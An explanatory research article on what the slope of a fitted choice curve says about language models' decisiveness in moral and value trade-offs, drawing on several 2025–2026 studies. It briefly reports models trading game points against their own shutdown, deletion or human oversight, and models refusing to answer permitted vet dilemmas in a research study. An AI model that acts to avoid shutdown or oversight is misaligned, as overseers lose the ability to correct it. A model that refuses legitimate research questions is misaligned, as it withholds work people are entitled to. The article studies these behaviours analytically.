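# The slope of a fitted choice curve as a measure of decisiveness in language models' value trade-offs

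## How a choice curve is fitted and what its slope measures

A choice curve summarizes how a language model's answers to a dilemma change as the stakes rise. Because a model often answers the same question differently on different occasions, a researcher can put one dilemma to it many times, count how often it takes each side, then raise the stakes a little and count again. The counts often form an S when plotted against the stakes, with nearly all answers on one side at low stakes, a mixture in between, and nearly all on the other side at high stakes. The midpoint of the curve is the stake at which the model picks each side half the time. The slope measures how abruptly the model switches sides as the stakes rise.

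The midpoint is fairly easy to interpret as the amount of one value at which the model starts to favor it over another. The slope is harder to interpret. Some researchers treat it as a measure of decisiveness, but uncertainty, noise or the model's training could produce the same slope. This dispute is hard to follow without knowing how researchers compute the slope.

### The experiment and the curve

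Suppose a model has to advise someone who has promised to keep a colleague's secret. If that person keeps the promise, a third person will lose x thousand dollars. The model must answer with one word, "keep" or "break". The researcher sets x to each whole number from 0 to 10, which gives eleven versions of the dilemma, and asks each version 50 times, for a total of 550 answers. Each question starts a new conversation, so earlier answers can't influence later ones.

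Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) used a similar design in *Beyond Mimicry*. They had models play a game in which the highest-scoring move also brought a penalty for the model, such as shutdown or a cut in computing capacity. In one version, they instead offered free time for a lower-scoring move. They ranked the intensity of the consequence from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each rank.

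To summarise answers of this kind, the researcher fits a curve for the probability P(x) that the model says "break" at stake x:

P(x) = ε/2 + (1 − ε)·σ(k(x − μ))

Here μ is the midpoint, k is the slope and ε is the lapse rate. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

The number that goes into σ is a log-odds. If a model breaks the confidence 80% of the time, the odds of breaking are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and the log-odds is the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Even odds have a log-odds of zero, and a model that mostly keeps the confidence has a negative log-odds. Leaving lapses aside, the formula assumes that the log-odds of breaking rises linearly with the loss, by k for every extra thousand dollars, which multiplies the odds by e^k. A model's actual answers may not follow this line, so the assumption can be tested against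 the data.

The lapse rate ε is the share of answers that ignore the stake. The formula treats these answers as coin flips, so the curve runs from ε/2 to 1 − ε/2 instead of from 0 to 1. With ε = 0.04, for example, about one answer in 50 would be "keep" even at an enormous loss.

### Fitting k and μ

Say the 50 answers at each stake, from 0 to 10, contain these numbers of "break": 4, 6, 9, 13, 19, 25, 31, 37, 41, 44 and 46. The standard way to find k and μ is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that would have made these particular counts most probable. If y is the number of "break" answers at a stake x, and lapses are set aside for the moment, the quantity to maximise is

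ℓ(k, μ) = Σ [ y·ln P(x) + (50 − y)·ln(1 − P(x)) ]

with the sum running over all eleven stakes. A computer tries values of k and μ, moves in whichever direction raises ℓ, and stops when no small change helps. For the counts above it stops at k = 0.50 and μ = 5.0.

At a loss of 3, the model broke the confidence 13 times in 50, or 26% of the time. A curve with k = 0.5 and a midpoint of 5 predicts a 27% chance of "break" there, while a curve with k = 1 and the same midpoint predicts 12%. The observed count is about 40 times as probable under the shallower curve. The best fit is the curve that makes the counts at all the stakes, taken together, most probable. With no lapses, this curve matches both the observed number of "break" answers and the sum of the stakes at which the model gave them.

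Statistical packages usually write the same curve as log-odds = β₀ + β₁x, so the slope k is β₁ and the midpoint is −β₀/β₁. Mikaelson and colleagues computed the midpoint this way and call it the switch point. A curve can be fitted even if the model's choices never switch. Of their 48 pairings of a model with a type of consequence, 23 showed a statistically significant effect of intensity, and only 15 had a midpoint inside the range they tested. At the other extreme, if a model goes from always "keep" to always "break" between two neighbouring stakes, no finite slope fits best, which statisticians call separation.

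The lapse rate can change the fitted slope a great deal. Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I* gives an example from a visual detection task with six blocks of 50 trials. The observer answered every trial correctly in the block with the strongest stimulus until the last, when a blink led to a wrong guess. That one answer lowered the block's score from 100% to 98% and cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. A steep curve puts P extremely close to 1 at a strong stimulus, so one wrong answer there adds a very large penalty through the term ln(1 − P). With no lapse rate available, the fit can reduce that penalty only by flattening the whole curve. When Wichmann and Hill let the lapse rate vary between 0 and 0.06, the slope was 1.062, close to its value before the blink. A researcher who fixes the lapse rate ε at zero may therefore describe a model as gradual when it in fact switches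 abruptly and gives an occasional stray answer.

### What a given slope amounts to

With ε = 0 the slope converts into quantities that are easier to picture.

The derivative of the logistic function is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest at z = 0, where it equals ½ × ½ = ¼. Since z = k(x − μ), the chain rule multiplies this by k, so the curve rises at a rate of k/4 at its midpoint. With a slope of k = 0.5, each extra thousand dollars near the midpoint adds about 12.5 percentage points to the share of "break" answers.

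The slope k determines how much the stake must change for the probability to rise from 10% to 90%. A probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9 and a log-odds of −ln 9, and a probability of 90% has a log-odds of +ln 9. The difference is 2 ln 9, or about 4.39. The log-odds rises by k per unit of stake, so the stake must change by 2 ln 9/k ≈ 4.39/k units. Some researchers report the width s = 1/k instead of the slope, in which case the required change is about 4.39s. Both k and s depend on the unit of the stake (a slope per dollar is a thousandth of the slope per thousand dollars), so their raw values cannot be compared directly between different dilemmas.

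Two hypothetical models have the same midpoint, a loss of 5 thousand dollars, but the gradual model has a slope of 0.5 and the abrupt model a slope of 5.

| Loss (thousand dollars) | Gradual model (k = 0.5): share of "break" | Abrupt model (k = 5): share of "break" |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27%, about 13 answers in 50 | under 0.01%, in practice 0 in 50 |
| 5 | 50%, about 25 in 50 | 50%, about 25 in 50 |
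| 7 | 73%, about 37 in 50 | over 99.99%, in practice 50 in 50 |

The gradual model goes from 10% to 90% over 8.8 thousand dollars, nearly the whole range of the experiment. The abrupt model does so over 0.88 thousand, less than one step. Reporting only the midpoints would hide this difference, because both are at 5 thousand. At a loss of 3 thousand, the gradual model answers "break" about one time in four and the abrupt one practically never. At exactly 5 thousand, the two are equally unpredictable. The slope therefore measures how far from the midpoint a case must be before a model's answers become consistent, and has no bearing on how consistent they are at the midpoint.

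### Where the slope comes from

The method is much older than language models. Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of perception in the nineteenth century, described a procedure for presenting a fixed set of stimuli many times in irregular order and recording how often the observer responds to each. CUNY Pressbooks' *Psychophysical Methods* gives an example in which a participant always sees a light of 36 units and never sees one of 1 unit. The S-shaped curve through the responses crosses 50% at 17.5 units, which serves as the threshold. Psychologists call this curve the psychometric function. According to Murray and Link, in *Measuring Psychological Magnitudes*, it entered the field rather late, through the work of F. M. Urban.

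In this setting, the slope measures an observer's sensitivity. Dzhafarov and Colonius find a definition of sensitivity in Fechner's writings that they consider surprisingly modern. It is the rate at which the probability of judging one stimulus greater than another grows with the difference between them, which is the slope of the curve. An observer with a steep curve can tell apart stimuli that differ very little.

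In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (2026), for example, Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues asked professional test drivers to judge whether the second of two accelerations was higher or lower than the first. They fitted a logistic curve to each driver's answers by maximum likelihood and calculated the just-noticeable difference, which is the average distance from the 50% point to the 25% and 75% points. For a logistic curve with slope k, this distance is ln 3/k, so a smaller just-noticeable difference means a steeper slope. One driver's just-noticeable difference was 1.7%, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.65 per percentage point. Another's was 7.8%, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.14.

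The first of these drivers can reasonably be said to have the finer sense of acceleration, because we know from the simulator which acceleration was higher. A driver who answers otherwise is wrong, so a shallow curve reflects errors. Even here, the interpretation can be uncertain. One driver's answers were so scattered around the fitted curve that Lilljebjörn and colleagues suspected learning effects, fatigue or lapses of attention.

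The dilemma about the secret has no equivalent of the simulator. When the gradual model outputs "break" 13 times in 50 at a loss of 3 thousand dollars, nobody can count those 13 answers as mistakes, because the experimenter cannot measure the loss at which breaking a confidence becomes right, even if one holds that there is a moral fact of the matter. The curve fits as well as before and still gives a value for k, but there is no longer a reason to call that value sensitivity. The same difficulty has turned up in medical imaging. *Deep Generative Classification of Blood Cell Morphology* (2024) applied psychometric curves to a model's uncertainty about blood cells, which has no ground truth, and so had to judge the curves by how well they fitted and how well they separated different observers.

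Research on economic choice had already applied the curve to choices with no correct answer. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, mice chose between two juices offered in varying amounts. The curve's midpoint gave the relative value of the juices, and the researchers interpreted its steepness as the inverse of choice variability. This description is more cautious than "sensitivity" because it doesn't specify why the choices vary.

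One explanation for the S-shaped curve is that attention takes effort. In *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, Zhang (2025) argues that people's choices reflect both what they value and how well they understand the situation, and shows mathematically that a decision maker will produce an S-shaped curve if finer discrimination takes more effort. In a simulation, raising the reward for a correct choice from 20 to 160 roughly doubled the fitted slope, from 7.8 to 15.8, while the midpoint stayed at 0.50. So, at least in theory, the slope can change a lot while the point at which the decision maker is evenly split stays the same. It is unclear whether anything like this limit on attention operates in a language model, and the simulation assumes a correct choice, which the dilemma lacks.

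### Why one prompt gets different answers

A person who faced the same dilemma 50 times in a row would remember the earlier answers and probably repeat them, but a language model's answers can vary because of how it generates text. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice, with a setting called the sampling temperature controlling how strongly the draw favours the most likely words.

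If the model must answer with a single word and assigns "break" a probability of 27%, about 13 or 14 of 50 fresh conversations will end in "break". The choice curve then shows how that probability changes as the loss in the prompt grows. If the model writes out some reasoning first, chance affects every word, and two conversations that diverge early may end in opposite choices, each supported by its own argument.

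A model's answers can still vary when it always picks the most likely word. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Because of rounding, the sums then differ slightly, sometimes by enough to change a word. But most of the variation in an ordinary experiment comes from the random draw, and how that draw works does not determine what the probabilities represent.

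There are four main ways to read the slope. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) fits a logistic curve using the model's own graded rating of the dilemma in place of an external stake, and calls the curve's width s the model's decisiveness. On this reading, a steep curve means that the model nearly always gives the same verdict on the same case. Others could take a gradual curve as a sign that the model weighs both sides, or is uncertain between them, and would then not count steepness as a merit. On a third reading, a shallow slope is just noise, an inconsistency in the answers that reflects no view about secrets or losses. Finally, steepness may come from preference training, which Anthropic's documentation describes as the stage at which developers push a model towards answers that people have ranked higher. In that case, k would reflect how the developers trained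 the model more than how it handles the dilemma.

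## The view that a steep slope shows a decisive model

The case for treating a steep slope as decisiveness is that a model with a definite leaning should reach the same verdict on identical runs, and only a change in the stakes should reverse it. The same reasoning applies to an adviser with a settled view that the promise to keep the colleague's secret should hold unless a third person stands to lose more than about $5,000. This adviser should say "keep" every time the loss is $3,000 and "break" every time it is $7,000, because nothing relevant changes between one asking and the next. An adviser who says "break" one time in four at $3,000 either has no settled view or has one that doesn't control the answers.

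Simply counting repeated answers would measure decisiveness badly, because the result would depend on how close the researcher's cases happened to lie to the midpoint. The width s = 1/k avoids this problem. A small width would mean that the model gives a firm verdict even when it leans only slightly towards one option.

All of this assumes that the model has a leaning, and forced choices alone can't establish that it does. Huang therefore measured the leaning separately, with graded ratings, and then checked how closely the forced choices followed it.

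### Ratings and forced choices

Huang tested ten frontier models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty established moral dilemmas, about subjects such as sacrificing some people to save others, redistributing money and assisted dying. Each dilemma offers a choice between an action that follows cost-benefit reasoning and one that follows a moral rule. Most models were tested at several reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations. The study had 1.35 million trials, each a new conversation at a sampling temperature of 1. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer the two that involve a vet.

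Huang measured a model's stance, θ, by asking it to rate how acceptable each course was in 24 conditions that varied the course, the scale, the wording and which end of the scale meant approval. θ is the average rating of the cost-benefit course minus the average rating of the rule course, with both rescaled to 0–1. For example, average ratings of 0.6 and 0.4 give θ = 0.2. θ can range from −1 to 1, and zero means the two average ratings are equal.

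The ratings were fairly stable, with a typical spread in θ of 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent questions, on a scale two units long. In a separate test, the models wrote decisions in their own words, and judge models from two families both found a clear commitment in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. Those decisions correlated with θ at a median of 0.87. The verdicts do seem to reflect an underlying leaning, as the decisiveness reading requires.

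The forced choices came in pairs. One question asked whether the model approved of the cost-benefit course and the other whether it opposed it, and the model had to answer yes or no. A model that favours the course should say yes to the first and no to the second. Huang fitted the pair with

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here p₊ is the probability that the model chooses the cost-benefit course when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ is the probability that it does so when "no" endorses it. m is the effect of the question's form on the answer, in the same units as θ, and a positive m favours "yes". s is the width, which Huang calls moral decisiveness.

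If θ = 0.2, m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, then for the "approve" question (0.2 + 0.1)/0.2 is 1.5, and the model endorses the course 82% of the time. For the "oppose" question, (0.2 − 0.1)/0.2 is 0.5, so the figure is 62%. If s were 0.05 instead, the two figures would be 99.8% and 88%. With no pull (m = 0), the formula is the choice curve of the previous section with θ in place of the stake, a midpoint of zero and a slope of 1/s. Huang fitted the same formula a second time with m as the pull towards whichever option came first on the page.

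### Widths from 0.03 to 0.95

The fitted width s ranged from 0.03 for Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning to 0.95 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning. At s = 0.03, the share of cost-benefit verdicts climbs from 10% to 90% while θ rises by only 0.13. At s = 0.95, even a dilemma with θ = 1 would produce the cost-benefit verdict just 74% of the time. The temperature setting was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference, and a check on two open-weight models also distinguished s from temperature.

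The width of 0.95 probably overstates the model's hesitation, though. It comes from the fit for printed position, while the approve/oppose fit for the same configuration gives 0.39. Sonnet 4.5 had a very strong pull towards "no". With its fitted values, a dilemma at θ = 0.5 yields the cost-benefit verdict about 28% of the time under "approve" and 97% under "oppose". The position fit averages over both questions, which gives about 62%, and a single curve through that point needs a width of about 1.0. Huang trusts only the direction of this pull, not its size, so the calculation is rough. It still suggests that the large width reflects the difference between the two wordings more than hesitation within either. Across the approve/oppose fits, the widths range from 0.03 to 0.39.

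That is still a large range, but each fit uses only 18 dilemmas, and many models in the middle have overlapping 95% intervals. The intervals at the extremes do not overlap, running from 0.01 to 0.11 for Opus 5 at maximum reasoning and from 0.25 to 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning. The formula also has no lapse rate, so a few stray answers on one-sided dilemmas would make a model look less decisive than it is.

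In the approve/oppose fits, reasoning reduced the slope s in one family of models but not in another. If s measures how firmly a model turns a leaning into a verdict, one might expect reasoning to reduce it in both.

| Model | Width s, reasoning off | Width s, most reasoning tested |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
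| Claude Opus 5 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.23 | 0.27 |

The increases for the GPT models are within the margin of error, so Huang's measure does not show that they became more decisive after reasoning. They did become more consistent in the ordinary sense, giving the same verdict on the same case more reliably. The share of GPT-5.5's choice probabilities close to 0% or 100% rose from 47% to 69%, and GPT-5.4 mini's share rose from 22% to 58%.

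A likely explanation is that the curve is fitted across different dilemmas. Suppose a model gives the same verdict every time on each of the 18 dilemmas, but on three of them the verdict goes against its own rating. No steep curve centred on θ = 0 can fit those three, so the fitted curve is wide. GPT-5.5's results are consistent with this, since the curve explained 86% of the variation in its choices when it answered without reasoning and 77% when it reasoned at high effort. The width s therefore depends on both how firm a model's verdicts are and how well they agree with its ratings.

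### How a narrow width can hide the pull of the wording

The formula shows why changes in wording can still affect a decisive model, even though its answers barely move on most dilemmas. The two hypothetical models below have the same pull, m = 0.1, and differ only in width. Each cell gives the share of cost-benefit verdicts under "approve" and then under "oppose".

| Stance θ | Narrow model (s = 0.03) | Wide model (s = 0.3) |
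|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% and 3% | 58% and 42% |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% and 97% | 73% and 58% |
| 0.4 | over 99.9% and over 99.9% | 84% and 73% |

At θ = 0.4 only the wide model appears to have a problem, but on an evenly balanced dilemma the wording changes the narrow model's choice almost completely.

The area between the "approve" and "oppose" curves is 2m whatever the width. With many dilemmas spread evenly from −1 to 1, the average gap between the two questions would therefore be about m for both models. Huang's data come close to this. Haiku 4.5 without reasoning had an average word pull of 0.40 towards "no" and a fitted m of 0.42 in the same direction, and across all 23 configurations the two measures gave nearly the same ranking. But the narrow model's gap lies almost entirely in a band 0.2 units wide, where one would expect about two of 18 dilemmas. If none falls there, the measured bias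 is close to zero.

Three configurations with a near-zero average bias differed for this reason. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 of 18 dilemmas near enough to its tie for a pull to show, yet its fitted m was only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash had only three such dilemmas. Its pull towards "no" was small in units of θ, at 0.06, but larger than the curve's width of 0.05. On an evenly balanced dilemma, the fit therefore implies 23% cost-benefit verdicts under "approve" and 77% under "oppose". A pull towards the first-printed option partly cancelled this effect in the average. For Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, the curve was too steep to estimate from the data how large the pull was relative to the width.

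Huang describes GPT-5.4 mini as genuinely robust in the main text but is more careful in the supplement, treating a near-zero fit as a failure to detect a pull. The interval for the model's m runs from −0.12 to 0.09, which does not rule out a pull as large as the 0.11 found in Sonnet 4.6.

The results for Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning are a more direct problem for the argument from identical runs. With "yes" printed first, the model's average gap between the two questions was −0.91, where −1 is the most extreme value possible. It answered "no" almost every time, both when asked whether it approved and when asked whether it opposed. A researcher who repeated either question fifty times would get very consistent answers but couldn't tell from them whether the model approved or opposed.

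Comparing "approve" with "oppose" does not detect every such pull. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a gap of only −0.08 on that test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order, the model showed a pull of 0.42 towards whichever verdict was affirmative. The pull fell to 0.13 when Huang rewrote the whole question instead of swapping one verb, so part of it was due to the verb-swap wording. A claim that a model is decisive needs at least some evidence that its verdicts stay the same when the question is reworded.

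### From ratings back to stakes

The horizontal axis in Huang's fits is the model's own rating across different dilemmas. In the example of the secret, it is a sum of money within one dilemma. The two slopes are related but not interchangeable.

Suppose that near the midpoint each extra thousand dollars raises the model's rating of breaking the confidence, relative to keeping it, by g. The probability of "break" is then σ(g(x − μ)/s), so the slope per thousand dollars is

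k = g/s

With s = 0.1, the slope is 0.5 when g = 0.05, as for the gradual model in the previous section, and 5 when g = 0.5, as for the abrupt model. The two models would be equally decisive by Huang's measure, but the abrupt model's ratings change faster with the money. A steep slope in a stake experiment could therefore mean that the model turns small leanings into firm choices, or that its leaning changes sharply over a small range of losses. Asking for ratings at every stake, alongside the forced choices, would distinguish these two explanations.

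The masking effect carries over because it depends only on the shape of the curve. If every loss in the experiment is far from the midpoint, the researcher will miss any influence the wording has on the model's choices, and with a steep curve very few losses are close enough to reveal it. Stakes also have an advantage over ratings because the researcher sets them exactly and changes nothing else, so a disagreement between one dilemma's rating and its verdict can't flatten the curve.

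### Firmer preferences in more capable models

Research on how preferences change as models improve gives some support to the decisiveness reading. If gradual curves reflected immaturity, more capable models should have firmer preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, from a set of 500 that included receiving a kayak and a 10% fall in global poverty. They usually asked each question ten times, at a temperature of 1, and presented the outcomes in both orders. Average confidence in the preferred outcome rose with the models' scores on a general knowledge test.

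The paper notes that greater confidence could accompany "merely random arrangements" of preferences. A model might choose firmly between every two outcomes and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues therefore counted such cycles and found that their rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Together, the two results make a better case than confidence alone, because firm but random preferences would produce many cycles.

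They also fitted a model in which each outcome has an average utility and a spread around it:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

In this formula μₓ and μᵧ are average utilities, not midpoints, σₓ and σᵧ are the spreads, and Φ is an S-shaped function similar to the logistic. Confidence depends on the distance between two utilities relative to their spreads, so it has the same ambiguity as k = g/s. Capable models could have less random variation, or their average utilities could be further apart. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a version that fixes every spread at 1. It uses "decisiveness" to mean a different quantity, a score from 0 for an ambivalent model to 1 for one with a stable ranking.

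One of Mazeika and colleagues' examples is a stake experiment with only three amounts. GPT-4o consistently chose a car over $1,000, and $10,000 over the car. When the amount was $3,000, it chose whichever option was labeled A. The researchers counted this as indifference because averaging the two orders gives 50%, and their fitted utilities predicted other choices better when they did so. But GPT-4o answered each version of the question the same way every time, so a model can be at the midpoint of the curve without varying its answer to any one prompt.

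These results rest on what models said they preferred. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) describes most of the outcomes as abstract or unrealistic, and instead studies revealed preferences, which are inferred from choices, on real-world tasks. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that larger and newer models also gave firmer answers in moral scenarios. In many scenarios, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose an action between 25% and 75% of the time, while models such as GPT-5.1 mostly chose it close to 0% or 100% of the time. The paper suggests preference training as the likely cause, which would be a different explanation of steepness. It also measured how often models chose an action in fixed scenarios, not slopes, and a model's choices can be nearly unanimous just because the scenarios lie far from its midpoints.

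It is less clear whether the firmer preferences form a single ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the utility fits on seven recent models, and the fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied a stricter test. If a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then under any single ranking with random noise it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. GPT-OSS 20B broke this rule more than noise allows, and models' preferences remained inconsistent even when the prompt and the order of options stayed the same. The two findings are compatible, since a ranking can predict which option usually wins and still be wrong about how often it wins. The stricter test matters more here because a slope depends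 on how often each option wins.

A model's stated preferences may also fail to motivate what it does, even when its answers are firm. The subtitle of *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* calls this a "utility-behavior gap".

### Crude rules and fixed refusals

A model could also look decisive because it applies a crude rule, such as always answering "keep" however much the third person would lose. It would give the same verdict on the same case every time, which is what decisiveness means, but its choice curve would be flat, with a slope of zero and no midpoint. The model would therefore count as decisive on a simple consistency score but not on the slope.

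A model that refuses consistently may not have a stable policy of refusing. In Huang's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of 480 rating questions about the two vet dilemmas in each of two configurations. In a third configuration, which allowed up to 8,000 tokens of thinking, it refused none, although it typically used only seven of those tokens.

A threshold rule is a harder problem for this view. A model that always answers "break" above $5,000 and "keep" below it would have the steepest possible curve, even if it ignored how serious the secret is and whether the third person can afford the loss. Its slope would be at least as steep as that of a model that had carefully weighed these factors and reached a firm conclusion.

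Current models do seem to rely on rules. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, most models chose the rule-breaking action less than a quarter of the time in most scenarios. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) had models choose which of two patients should receive a kidney and explicitly allowed them to flip a coin, which they did far less often than people. A firm choice between two closely matched patients could reflect either a fine judgment or a habit of always picking someone. Asking models to reason first doesn't resolve this ambiguity. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) found that reasoning prompts often made verdicts on trolley problems more decisive but also increased ethical divergence, so firmer verdicts did not mean that models were converging on a shared answer.

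Huang's design gives some protection against the simplest rules, because the verdicts have to follow ratings that vary widely between dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash had one of the smallest widths, and Huang found reasoning typical of a utilitarian in a sample of its responses, but it did not always choose the cost-benefit course. It gave that course a stance of +0.99 in a dilemma about Rwanda, where every other model's stance was negative, and −0.98 in the Robin Hood dilemma. A more elaborate rule could still have shaped both its ratings and its choices.

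Defenders of this view can reply that "decisive" describes how firm a verdict is, not how good the reasons for it are. People who live by simple rules are often decisive. The reply is fair, but it means that a steep slope is no evidence of careful judgment. Changing other features of the case would give better evidence. If the secret becomes trivial, a model that takes the secret's importance into account should break the confidence at a smaller loss, perhaps $1,000 instead of $5,000, while a model with a fixed threshold should still switch at $5,000. Both models' curves could be equally steep before and after the change, so only the movement of the midpoint would distinguish them.

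## The view that a gradual slope shows weighing or uncertainty

On the opposite view, a gradual slope is the better sign of judgment. In the example of the secret, the abrupt model answers "keep" more than 99% of the time when the third person stands to lose $4,000, and "break" more than 99% of the time when the loss is $6,000. Sensible people could disagree about both cases, and an adviser who found either one obvious would seem to be overlooking a consideration. With a gradual curve, each extra thousand dollars makes "break" only somewhat more likely. One might expect this pattern if both the loss and the promise matter.

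The weak point in this argument is that weighing two values doesn't by itself produce divided answers. A model that weighed the loss against the promise accurately, and always chose the one with more weight, would switch abruptly at $5,000, even if its ratings of the two options changed gradually. Something else has to make the answers vary at a fixed stake, and defenders of the view have at least three possible explanations.

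### Uncertainty, near-equality and disagreement

A gradual slope may mean that the model is uncertain which side is right. Suppose that at a loss of $3,000 it assigns a 27% probability to "break" being the right answer. If it also answers "break" 27% of the time, its choice curve plots its uncertainty, and the width s measures how unsure it is about where the right threshold lies. But by the model's own estimate, always answering "keep" would be right 73% of the time, while dividing its answers this way would be right only 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 61% of the time. An uncertain model that maximized its expected accuracy would therefore have an abrupt curve. So a steep slope doesn't rule out uncertainty, and a gradual one shows it only if the model's uncertainty affects how often it gives each answer.

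Alternatively, the model may rate the two sides nearly equal over a wide range of losses and pick more or less arbitrarily. It could give these ratings with high confidence. An extra thousand dollars then hardly changes the model's rating, so g is small in the formula k = g/s from the previous section.

A gradual slope may instead reflect disagreement among the people whose writing shaped the model's answers. If 27% of them would break the confidence at $3,000 and 73% would at $7,000, a model that imitated them in proportion would produce a gradual curve, as a survey of them would, even if each person had a sharp threshold and no uncertainty about it.

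These explanations of a gradual slope imply different behavior. An uncertain model should report low confidence and choose an option such as "I need more information" if it has one. A model that finds the sides nearly equal should choose "equal" when it can, perhaps with high confidence. A model that is imitating a population should choose each side as often as survey respondents from that population do at each level of the stakes.

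### A scoring system that puts smooth change first

Mikaelson and colleagues gave gradual curves better scores. They tested eight models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families on a game that offered a choice of 1, 2 or 3 points. The game had six scenarios. One was the free-time version, and in the other five the penalty for taking 3 points was shutdown, reduced computing capacity, restricted capabilities, human oversight or a risk of deletion.

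They then sorted the 48 pairings of a model with a scenario into four tiers.

| Tier | Effect size d | Pattern required | Pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | above 0.8 | gradual | 1 |
| Threshold-based | above 0.5 | gradual or abrupt switch | 4 |
| Weak | above 0.2 | any | 17 |
| No trade-off | all other cases | none | 26 |

The top three tiers also require a statistically significant effect of intensity. The effect size d is the difference between a choice's average share at intensities 0–5 and at 6–10, divided by the spread of the shares within those two ranges. A pattern counts as gradual if the share never reverses direction and changes by at least 15 percentage points overall, in fairly even steps. An abrupt switch also never reverses direction, but includes a jump of more than 30 points.

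The one adaptive case was Gemini 2.5 Pro facing capability restrictions. Its log-odds of taking the 3 points fell by 0.72 for each step of intensity, so its probability of taking them fell from 90% to 10% over about six steps, with a midpoint of 5.15. Mikaelson and colleagues say that its smooth transitions "suggest genuine value-weighing mechanisms".

The paper mostly assumes that a gradual slope shows weighing or uncertainty. It calls smooth change the strongest evidence of coherent preferences but gives no reason why a preference with a sharp threshold would be less coherent. It also counts both of the top tiers as coherent. Elsewhere it describes an abrupt switch as weighing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the points until the chance of deletion reached 50%, and the paper calls this "more logical" than the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.1, which gave up the points at the first sign of risk.

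The scoring also has problems, and Mikaelson and colleagues concede that its cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both switched completely between two neighbouring intensities of deletion risk, but their effect sizes (d) were 0.58 and 2.89. These differ only because the models switched at different points on the scale, and d always compares intensities up to 5 with those above 5.

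The ban on reversals also often excludes the gradual curves that the scoring is meant to reward. By a rough calculation, with 50 answers per intensity, a model whose true curve had Gemini's slope and midpoint would pass only about one time in three, because chance alone would usually produce a small reversal. Mikaelson and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 10 answers per intensity, telling the models that it was the final round. Gemini's slope was almost the same, at −0.73, but its pattern no longer counted as gradual and it fell to the weak tier.

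Another reason for caution about the adaptive case is that the prompt on capability restrictions defined 0 as no *shutdown* time and 10 as the longest *shutdown* imaginable, apparently by mistake. Gemini's gradual response may partly reflect doubt about what the number meant.

The paper's summary figures are also inconsistent. The abstract gives the share of coherent pairings as 10.4%, which matches the five in the top two tiers, but the introduction gives 8.3%, which would be four. The paper puts the number of models at seven in some places and eight in others, and its text discusses two threshold-based cases, but the full results list four. The counts in the table above come from the full results and add up to 48.

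At a minimum, improving an option should never make a model less likely to choose it. This is a fairer test of weighing because it does not favour smooth change over abrupt change. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) applied it to 100 of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues had used. They prepared seven versions of each outcome, from worst to best, and kept only sets whose order another model could recover. They then had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, at a sampling temperature of zero. GPT-5.4 met the requirement in 41% of the resulting curves without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini met it in 54% and 74%.

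Even with reasoning, about two in five of GPT-5.4's curves contained a reversal. A researcher could fit a logistic curve to such answers and get a shallow slope, which would look like careful weighing even though improving an option had sometimes made the model less likely to choose it. Researchers have to check the plotted shares before interpreting the slope.

### What the economics of noisy judgment predicts

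The best evidence that a gradual response can show uncertainty comes from people. Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, studied people's doubts about which decision is best for them. In one experiment, 500 participants named the sure sum that was worth as much to them as a lottery, such as a 25% chance of $20. They then said how certain they were that their true valuation lay within 50 cents of that sum. The valuations of more uncertain participants changed less as the chance of winning rose, and their answers varied more when they faced the same problem again. When the researchers made the problems harder, for instance by writing the probabilities as algebraic expressions, uncertainty rose and the responses became flatter.

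Enke and Graeber explain this with a simple model, in which a person's average decision is

E[a] = λ·a* + (1 − λ)·d

Here a* is the decision that would be best for the person, d is a default in the middle (not the effect size above), and λ is the weight given to deliberation, which lies between 0 and 1 and falls as thinking becomes noisier. If λ = 0.5, a $4 difference in what two lotteries are truly worth produces a $2 difference in the stated valuations.

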